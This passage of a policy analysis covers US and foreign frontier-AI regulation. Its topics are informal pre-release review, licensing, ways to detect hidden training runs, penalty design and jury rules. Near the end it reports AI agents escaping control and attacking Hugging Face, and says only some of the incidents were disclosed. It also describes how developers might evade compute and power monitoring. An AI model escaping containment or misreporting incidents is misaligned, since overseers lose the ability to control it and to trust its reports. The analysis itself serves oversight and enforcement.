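The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it is. It says the government decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it, without explicit authority from Congress. The Center's main argument is that a threat backs the government's requests. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them from the public. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks later. Reddy adds that developers also have a commercial incentive to cooperate, because those that do get a say in who receives early access.

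The government can answer that the order makes participation voluntary and sets no penalty for declining. De Mooy, though a critic, accepts that the government has no statutory power to make developers hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act. She also considers security review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test could show attackers which abilities worry the government most. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

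OpenAI may have agreed to the 12-day delay out of fear, but it may also have wanted good relations with the government or shared its concern. Still, refusing would have been a large risk for a developer that had just watched the government cut off a competitor's models. Although the review is not legally a licence, a cautious developer would probably treat it as one.

De Mooy would keep the technical tests classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, just as export rules have long listed the encryption strengths they cover. She would also limit how long a review could last, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. With these changes, Larch would get most of what it would want from a licensing statute without having to hold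 a licence.

### Objections to licensing

The main argument for licensing is that it can stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone, whereas lawsuits come after the harm is done. Green-Lowe adds that voluntary standards work only if every leading developer follows them, and that commercial pressure makes this unlikely.

Critics reply that licensing would protect the companies already at the top, because rich companies can more easily pay compliance costs and their lawyers soon learn what officials prefer. The $1 billion exemption deals with the costs fairly well, since a company that can afford that much training can afford an audit, but it does less to prevent favouritism. A new company with $2 billion and no record would still do badly if officials scored its reputation, so a fair statute would leave reputation out. ControlAI's application licences are harder to defend against this criticism,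 since they would burden small companies that train no models.

More fundamentally, nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that many recent American bills note the lack of standards for assessing AI tools or the organisations that verify them. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same gap in a legislative blueprint from OpenAI, which specified the displacement of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors the scheme would need. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes the sceptical view.

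Green-Lowe replies that auditors would do better work with full access to the final model. That would help, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits in a related bill because they could expose trade secrets. Even with full access, auditors couldn't run tests that don't exist. For now, a licence could sensibly depend on things an inspector can check, such as whether the weights are secure and whether the developer can shut the model down. It should not certify that a model is "safe", because the public might trust the certificate more than the science justifies.

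Rulemaking is also slow. The 2024 draft gave its agency 30 months to write deployment rules for the most dangerous systems, and developers might release several generations of models in that time. To compensate, the draft let the agency update its technical definitions, hire faster and offer higher pay. The agency may still have difficulty finding staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, as short of resources and talent after recent departures.

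In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) would therefore avoid overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to act later. Green-Lowe would have the permit office build that ability by starting immediately to hire experts and collect data. He also doubts that the delay would let China overtake the United States, because he expects full testing to add about three weeks and the Act's security rules to slow the transfer of American technology.

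Some support for a statute comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, even though it considers pre-approval on the model of drug regulation deeply flawed and expects it to invite political pressure and capture by the regulated companies. Cato thinks the White House's informal process is worse in some respects. An agency acting under a statute would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals, within limits set by Congress. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have the export controls lifted, and Cato says the government justified them with verbal evidence and no expert report.

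Cato's comparison is persuasive if the statute is a good one. A statute would probably apply to more releases than the informal process does, and the 2024 draft shows that Congress could write one that left officials almost as much discretion as they have now. Even under that draft, though, a panel's refusal would be a formal decision that Larch could take to the appeal board and then to court. If Larch instead agreed to an official's request to delay its launch, it would be unclear what a court could review.

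## How can a regulator find an unregistered training run?

A duty to register has little force if developers expect nobody to notice when they ignore it. New York's public list will name the companies that have filed. To find the others, officials must look for the traces a training run leaves. A frontier run occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks, uses as much electricity as a small town and usually results in a product. A regulator can estimate in advance how large those traces should be.

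### Estimating the size of a run

One estimate starts from the model:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) on each token (a word fragment the model learns from). About two of these operations go into making a prediction and about four into correcting the error. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those, only the parameters in use are counted.

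The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training computation ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, so Larch's 100,000 chips, which run at this speed, need about a month.

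Training takes less time on newer chips. Nvidia's B200, in wide use in 2026, has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout, although developers find that harder to reach at 8 bits.

| Chip | Chip-days for 10^26 operations | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Chips needed for 10^25 in 90 days |
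|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 10^15 a second | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| B200, 16-bit | 1.3 million | 14,300 | 1,430 |
| B200, 8-bit | 640,000 | 7,100 | 710 |

An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates still has to guess the utilisation. In 90 days, 32,000 of the slower chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50%, so the estimate can fall on either side of the threshold depending on the guess. The two formulas can also give different totals, because the first leaves out repeated calculations and the second may include them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that chips sometimes repeat a calculation during training because fetching the stored result would be slower. If the law doesn't specify which count applies, a developer near the threshold can choose the lower one.

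### Tracking chips and checking cloud customers

Chip sales show who could carry out a large run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a registry in which owners would report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips, and describes it as a strong defence against distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several sites. But a registry records only ownership, so it can't show whether a company uses 30,000 chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. It also misses smuggled chips. Developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware, so they could add older, unregistered chips to registered ones and pass a threshold without the regulator knowing.

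Sales records also go out of date when chips move. One proposed remedy is for a trusted server to locate each chip by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers could narrow the location down to a region. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* predicts that the method will rule out distributed training if manufacturers build it into enough chips, but that would take years because the chips already in data centres would have to wear out first.

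Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these companies' billing and technical records already cover the core indicators a regulator would want. The companies could also check a customer's identity, real owners, key staff and purpose, as banks do with new clients. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 included identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

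*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. Providers wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code. On the slower chips in the table, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so a halfway warning would come at about 35 million. If Larch divided the run equally among three providers, each would count 23 million and none would issue a warning. The regulator could detect the split run if providers sent it their totals, but ordinary customers would lose some privacy. A developer that owns its data centre would still not be counted, because it has no provider.

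### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American law already requires some data centres to investigate their customers, though the purpose is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but for years it let Chinese companies rent the same chips elsewhere. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing cloud computing. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 greatly restricts such rentals. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

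The rule still regulates the movement of chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the slower chip in the table reaches its peak with 16-bit numbers, it rates 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold, as do about 333 B200s.

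This threshold is far below the scale of a frontier run. At 40% utilisation, 750 of the slower chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold applies across linked data centres, meaning sites that share work as a single system. If an operator in Malaysia rented a Chinese company 500 of these chips at one site and 300 at another, it would be above the threshold only if the sites were linked.

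The operator has to find out where its customer and the customer's ultimate parent are headquartered before it supplies the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls for "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control. Ignorance is a poor defence, because under US export regulations "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. For example, if a new Singapore company with no employees wants 1,000 chips and a Chinese group pays the deposit, the operator can't safely rely on a form on which the customer describes itself as Singaporean.

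An operator that relies on the exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, also needs to know something about the work itself. It has to keep checking its customers, too. If a Chinese group buys the customer a year later, Morrison Foerster's account suggests that the operator may need a licence to continue, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

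Parts of this approach predate the November rule. A chip rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 called for licence applicants to list remote users linked to China and seven other places. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports official guidance in May that chip exports to Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence even if the recipient is outside China. The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered companies if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

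The rule is of limited use for finding unregistered runs. It applies to certain customers whether or not they train anything, and its end-use control wouldn't apply to Larch if Larch were an American company renting 100,000 chips in Malaysia. In the longer term, its value may be in getting data centres used to establishing who their customers are. A legislature could then require them to count chip-hours and report large totals.

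### Measuring electricity

A large run also shows up in the electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a processor board that draws up to 850 watts, plus 250 watts of overhead. At that rate, 32,000 boards would draw about 35 megawatts, which any utility would notice. The pattern of power use can distinguish training from answering users' questions, though the total on the bill can't.

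During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. Serving users produces no steady rhythm because requests come and go continually. The training rhythm drifts because every chip must wait for the slowest one, and heat or network congestion can change the pace. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a sonar method for tracking drifting signals. From five minutes of power readings, taken at least twice a second, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

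Of eight ways tested to hide a run, the most successful escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the monitor still caught at least 87% of the runs over a whole day. In small training experiments, this method of concealment also required 93% to 267% more computation to get the same result. If the penalty were similar at full scale, matching an open run of 10^26 operations would take a hidden run about 2 × 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^26 operations, which would be a strong deterrent. However, the power readings came from a simulation rather than a working data centre, and the monitor detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other computing work with a similar cycle also triggers it.

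Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from real hardware with an external sensor. Kimpson then built a monitor that models permitted work and is designed to raise an alarm at anything else. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

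One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the rate held, 10,000 such sensors would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. A regulator would have to ignore isolated alarms and wait until several sensors raised alarms together. A more serious weakness is that the operator can corrupt the monitor's baseline by training a model while the regulator is recording "permitted" work. The monitor can then miss later training, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording.

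Power monitoring requires an installed meter, so officials can use it to check a developer's account of a known data centre. To find unknown data centres, they need records of chip sales, grid connections or building permits.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A regulator that knows about a data centre can ask its operator to explain how it used the chips, a method called compute accounting. The regulator estimates the total computing work the site could have done and checks how much of it the declared jobs account for. If too little remains for a large run, the operator can't have hidden one there.

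The accounts need to be nearly complete. Larch's 100,000 chips provide 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million of them, or about 8%. Larch would have to explain more than 92% of its capacity to rule out a hidden run of that size. For the European threshold of 10^25, it would have to explain more than 99%, which leaves almost no room for idle time, repairs or bad record-keeping. Combining several sites makes a hidden run harder to rule out, because the unexplained hours add up.

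The inspector also needs a way to test the declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. If Larch says it spent a week on weather simulations, the inspector picks an hour of that week, reruns the program and checks whether the output matches. Operators could instead keep some chips in small groups with slow connections to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't exchange updates fast enough to train one large model together.

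*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that would produce a receipt for each job without exposing the job's contents. A developer could add up the receipts to prove that it had trained nothing above the threshold. All these methods come from research on international agreements, where neither side trusts the other. A national regulator could begin with ordinary logs and spot checks, since it can punish a company that lies.

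### Evidence from people and finished models

Unlike someone measuring from outside, an auditor can compare a company's training logs with its chip invoices and ask why they differ. But Illinois's annual audits will apply only to large frontier developers, so they are more likely to reveal an undeclared run at a registered company than to find an unregistered company.

Employees can fill some of that gap. Engineers who schedule jobs on a cluster know roughly how big each job is and could tell a regulator about a run that doesn't appear in any filing. Kimpson and colleagues classify whistleblowing and staff interviews as methods that depend on trusting the operator's own employees. But secrecy inside the company limits what each person knows, and employees in countries that don't protect whistleblowers may reasonably stay silent.

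Incident reports come late, and a developer that has avoided registering is unlikely to file one. But a victim, cloud provider or security firm might report an attack by a model that no registered company admits to owning.

A released model is easier to examine. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can count the parameters and calculate how much training data it would take to reach a given amount of computation. A model that uses 400 billion parameters for every token would pass 10^26 operations after training on about 42 trillion tokens, so the regulator can ask whether the developer used more than that. If users can reach the model only through a website, officials have to infer its size from its speed, price and performance. Distilled models make performance a poor guide to computation. A model that stays inside the company provides none of this evidence.

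### Why thresholds leak, and how to repair them

Some developers stay below a registration threshold without hiding anything. They may divide the work among several sites or companies, stop early and continue training later, or use a more efficient method that reaches the same ability with less computation. Others may train in a country that does not require registration and offer the finished model elsewhere.

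The obvious way to deal with divided runs is to count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it takes place. The export rule similarly counts linked data centres together. Providers would then have to share their totals, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that software for recognising training also becomes less accurate when a run is spread across providers.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated later training. If a company fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, the bill would have also covered the resulting model. A company could have stayed just below either threshold, but the original model would have remained covered.

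More efficient training methods are the hardest to deal with. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough computation that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This test would have accounted for better algorithms, but developers would have had to predict performance before training. The final version dropped it and covered only runs above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million. Larch's run would have been covered at $2 a chip-hour, when it costs $144 million, but not at $1, when the same model would cost $72 million. The Responsible AI Act's $1 billion threshold has the same weakness.

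A legislature can let an agency update the threshold, and agencies usually act faster. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that opponents can challenge a regulation in court on more grounds than a statute. It would be sensible for Congress to set a starting figure and state clearly how far the agency may change it.

Training abroad is easier to cover if the duty to register also applies to deployment. New York's law requires a developer to file before it offers a frontier model in the state, wherever the training run took place. The launch then alerts officials to a run they may have missed. Without an international agreement, regulators would still be unable to reach a foreign company that does not release its model.

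### Existing powers to demand information

Some existing federal laws could also help officials investigate a suspected run. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act first. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act, and the president has delegated that power to the Commerce Department. Section 705 appears to have been the main legal basis for the training-run reports required under Executive Order 14110.

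Commerce had mostly used section 705 of the Defense Production Act for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, whereas the order required companies to report indefinitely. Critics argued that the Act is about production rather than restriction. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds that argument weak but accepts that continuous peacetime reporting raises a real concern about executive overreach. The 2019 renewal of the Act ran only until September 2025, so any new reporting requirement would depend on a later extension. De Mooy, writing in 2026, still treats the Act as available.

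Export controls give Commerce a less direct way to get information. A company that needs an export licence must explain what it is exporting and to whom, and Commerce can impose that requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. But the controls generally don't apply to software that its owner has published without restrictions, so they give officials little power over a developer that has already released its weights. Other possible sources of power include the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers, but each is limited. Funding conditions, for instance, bind only companies that take the money.

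A regulator cannot send a subpoena to a developer it has not identified. It might do better to start by asking a chip seller or cloud company for the names of its largest customers. It could then compare those names with the list of registered developers.

### Search limits and trade secrets

In the United States, officials generally need a warrant or the owner's consent to inspect a private data centre. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant to enter the non-public parts of a business without consent. This warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because the agency can show that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan instead of presenting evidence of a crime.

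The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, and in *New York v. Burger* (1987) it applied this exception to vehicle dismantlers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries and refused to add hotels. It also held that a hotel must be able to seek review by a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing to hand over guest records. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than hotels do, so a statute that relied on surprise inspections without warrants would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, and one that provided for subpoenas and administrative warrants would be safer. Officials can usually obtain a cloud company's billing records more easily, because customers have a weaker claim to privacy in business records that another company holds.

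A full inspection could expose trade secrets, including a model's design, the mix of its training data and the names of the developer's customers. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. The decision doesn't prevent an agency from demanding secrets, but it gives the agency good reason to settle the terms of confidentiality first. A government file on how every leading developer trains its models would also be an obvious target for spies.

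Chip-hour totals and power readings reveal little about a model, so developers have less reason to resist sharing them. Rerunning a job at a trusted data centre reveals much more, because the centre needs the code and at least some of the data. A regulator could start with the totals and readings, and ask for a rerun only when these figures don't match the developer's account.

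## What penalties should follow a breach?

The right response to a breach depends on what the developer did and why. If Larch files its New York disclosure statement three weeks late because an employee missed the date, it has gained almost nothing, so a reminder and a small fine should be enough. A false statement is worse, because officials and customers may act on it. A failure to register could be an oversight or an attempt to hide a training run, and officials need to know which before they can choose a sensible penalty. An unsafe deployment can injure people directly, so removing the danger matters more at first than punishing anyone.

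The penalties also have to differ enough to give a developer a reason to avoid the worse offence. If Larch could lose its deployment rights for filing a form late, it would risk no greater penalty by hiding the run altogether.

### Fines and recall powers in current law

Section 1427 of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalties apply if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework. The California section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) sets a single limit of $1 million per violation for much the same breaches, and lets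 only the state's attorney general sue.

New York's penalty limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Governor Hochul negotiated them down, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting penalties "modest".

Both penalty sections apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue would break either law by releasing a frontier model without the required report, but the state could punish it only under general business law.

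Neither section punishes a developer simply for releasing a dangerous model. Suppose Larch publishes a complete but weak framework, follows it and describes the risks honestly. If someone later uses its model to attack a hospital, the victims might sue for damages, but Larch would owe no fine under these sections as long as it reported the incident.

State legislators have also moved away from shutdown requirements. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no such requirement in newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

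The European Union has much stronger powers. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine can apply to negligent as well as intentional breaches, and to misleading answers to the Commission's questions. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks the same fine.

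The Commission has held these powers only since August 2026. Its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, came 13 months after it opened the investigations. On that timetable, a first fine under the AI Act would come no earlier than about September 2027.

South Korea's fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), but its minister can also order a company to stop or correct a violation. China's Interim Measures let officials warn a provider, order corrections and then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

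### When does a fine deter?

A company that considers only money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker developed this reasoning in 1968. In symbols, a fine deters if

p × F > G,

where p is the probability that the regulator detects and proves the breach, F is the fine and G is the gain.

Suppose Larch could earn an extra $100 million by skipping tests it promised in its framework and launching a month early. If the chance of detection is 25%, the fine must exceed $100 million ÷ 0.25, or $400 million, to deter this. If fines are capped at $1 million, the expected fine is only $250,000. Better detection would hardly help, because even if Larch were certain to be caught, a $1 million fine would take just 1% of the gain.

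Small fines work better for registration. Suppose Larch would save $200,000 a year in fees and staff time by not filing in New York. Larch is well known, so its chance of being caught is about 90%, and the penalty must exceed about $222,000 to deter it. New York's daily fine of $1,000 comes to $365,000 over a year, and Larch would still owe its unpaid fees.

An obscure company might have only a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty would then have to exceed $4 million to deter it, which is above New York's limit for a first violation. If chip records or customer checks raised the chance to 25%, a penalty of just over $800,000 would be enough. Such a company may also be hiding something more valuable than the filing fee, and the penalty would then have to be larger.

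The American fines are small relative to a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or about $7.7 million an hour.

| Sanction | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York, missing or false disclosure | $1,000 a day | Half a second per day |
| California, any violation; New York, first violation | Up to $1 million | 8 minutes |
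| New York, later violation | Up to $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, 3% of a year's turnover at the third-quarter rate | Up to $2.0 billion | 11 days |
| One-month suspension of all models | $5.5 billion in lost revenue | 30 days |

New York's original penalty limit of $30 million would have been about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day is only about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue.

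The EU figure assumes a full year at the third-quarter rate, but the Commission has to use the preceding year's turnover. This favours fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so a fine based on four quarters at that rate would be at most $168 million, less than a day's revenue a year later. A legislature could avoid this by basing fines on the four most recent quarters.

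These comparisons leave out the damage to a company's reputation. A public finding that Larch lied about safety might cost it more in lost contracts than any fine in the table. But a developer whose customers care mainly about speed and price could treat $1 million as a fee for breaking the rule. Fines for deliberate concealment and unsafe release are therefore better set as a percentage of revenue, though a fixed sum is enough for late filings.

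### The costs of stopping deployment

A suspension can meet the deterrence condition even when the chance of detection is low, which makes it attractive to a regulator that rarely detects breaches. If Larch had Anthropic's revenue and faced a one-month suspension, a 2% chance of detection would mean an expected loss of $110 million, more than the $100 million gain from the early launch.

However, much of the harm falls on people who broke no rule. A hospital that uses Larch's model to summarise records would lose access to it the same day Larch lost its revenue. Some customers could switch to a competitor within hours, while others would need months to test a replacement.

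A wrongful suspension is also harder to correct than a wrongful fine. If a court overturns a fine, the government can repay the money with interest, but it can't bring back the customers a developer lost during a suspension.

One way to decide whether a suspension is worthwhile is to multiply the probability that the model will cause harm by the harm the suspension would prevent, then compare the result with the suspension's cost. Suppose a month without Larch's models costs the company and its customers $5.5 billion. If the suspension would prevent a $100 billion disaster, a probability above 5.5% justifies it. If the damage would be $1 billion, the threshold in the state definitions of catastrophic risk, even certainty would not justify it on financial grounds alone, though a threat to people's lives would. Lost revenue is only a rough measure of the cost, since customers who switch easily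 lose little and those who can't may lose far more than they pay Larch.

Suspension is least effective for models whose weights the developer has already published, since criminals can keep using their copies and only the customers who obey the order lose access.

Severe sanctions can also discourage reporting. A developer that expects to lose its model after reporting an incident has a reason to keep quiet, so the law should treat a promptly reported incident much more leniently than a concealed one. These drawbacks suggest reserving suspension for serious, continuing danger and using fines to punish past breaches.

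### Steps between a fine and a suspension

Officials can often fix a problem without taking the model away. The mildest option is a cure period, which gives a company time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, for example, allows 60 days after the attorney general sends a notice. A cure period suits a late or incomplete form. A developer that deliberately hid a training run should not get one, because it could wait until officials found the run, then file the papers and pay nothing.

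Limiting access reduces a danger while keeping some of the model's benefits. Larch might switch off the model's ability to run code, or offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. This works only while Larch controls access.

If the problem is how Larch behaves, a regulator or court can appoint an independent monitor, at the company's expense, to inspect its tests and report to the authorities. A monitor makes more sense than another fine for a company that has repeatedly ignored its own framework, provided the monitor understands the technology and can see the internal records.

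A consent order is a settlement that binds the company to specific changes. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek fines if the company violates a consent order. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that settlement. A consent order can also require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models that the FTC said were built with improperly obtained photos.

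OpenAI already had a binding agreement with California when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes security commitments that OpenAI made in 2025, when Bonta cleared its restructuring. They included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The attack shows that an internal committee may not be enough and that officials need their own way of checking, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the agreement.

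A graduated system could combine these steps as follows.

| Breach | First response | If it was deliberate or continues |
|---|---|---|
| Late or defective filing | Short cure period | Daily fine |
| False statement | Public correction | Percentage fine; independent monitor |
| Failure to register | Immediate filing, with details of past runs | Percentage fine; audit of the company's computing records |
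| Unsafe deployment | Repair or limited access | Suspension until the developer removes the danger; percentage fine |

If officials have good evidence that a deployed model poses an immediate threat to life and limited access won't contain it, they should be able to go straight to suspension.

### Agency, judge or jury?

In the United States, the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many federal civil cases, which limits the fines that a federal agency can impose without going to court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The Court gave most weight to the purpose of the penalties, which was to punish wrongdoing rather than restore the status quo. It also found that the offence closely resembled common-law fraud, which juries traditionally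 decided.

The U.S. Supreme Court approved a different arrangement in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (June 2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for mishandling customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. The Court ruled against them eight to one because they had never been obliged to pay. If a company refuses to pay, no interest accrues, and the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case afresh to a jury. Justice Thomas agreed with that reading of the Seventh Amendment but would have returned the money because the companies had believed in good faith that they had to pay.

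Congress could give an AI regulator the same penalty process as the FCC. The regulator's officials would investigate, hear the developer's answer and propose a fine, and a jury would decide the case if the developer refused to pay. Congress could instead let the company choose between the agency and a federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Under the FCC's model, the Justice Department can decline to bring a case, so a president could protect a favoured developer by leaving its fine uncollected. The Research Service notes that Congress could reduce an agency's dependence on the department by letting the agency go to court itself.

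A federal agency might be able to impose a binding fine without a jury for a missed registration deadline but not for a lie about safety. *Jarkesy* left an exception for some duties created by statute that have no close equivalent in the common law. The missed deadline is more likely to fall within that exception, because a lie about safety looks much like fraud. The Court has never fully defined the exception, so a cautious Congress would provide for a jury in both cases.

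On the same day as the FCC ruling, the Court made it easier to take away unlawful profits. The SEC had demanded $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch, a trader who ran schemes to inflate the price of cheap stocks. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reports that courts can order such payments without proof that the victims lost money, because the defendant's gain determines the amount. This remedy could suit AI cases in which a company profited from a prohibited release but nobody can quantify the harm. Alone, though, it is a weak deterrent, because if the chance of detection were 25%, a company would still keep three-quarters of its profit on average.

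The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, so *Jarkesy* doesn't stop New York's office from imposing its $1,000 daily fines. State constitutions have their own jury rules. In 2020, California's Supreme Court held that a judge alone decides government claims for civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Two lawsuits filed against AI developers in November 2026 rely mainly on that law.

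### Two lawsuits seeking court orders

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the allegations summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27.

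The case shows how a state can use other laws against conduct that its AI statute covers poorly. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, whereas the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits and up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

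The size of the fine would depend on how the judge counted violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If the judge counted one violation for each of a million people who had read misleading statements, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A California appeals court allowed a large count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for some 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each, in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

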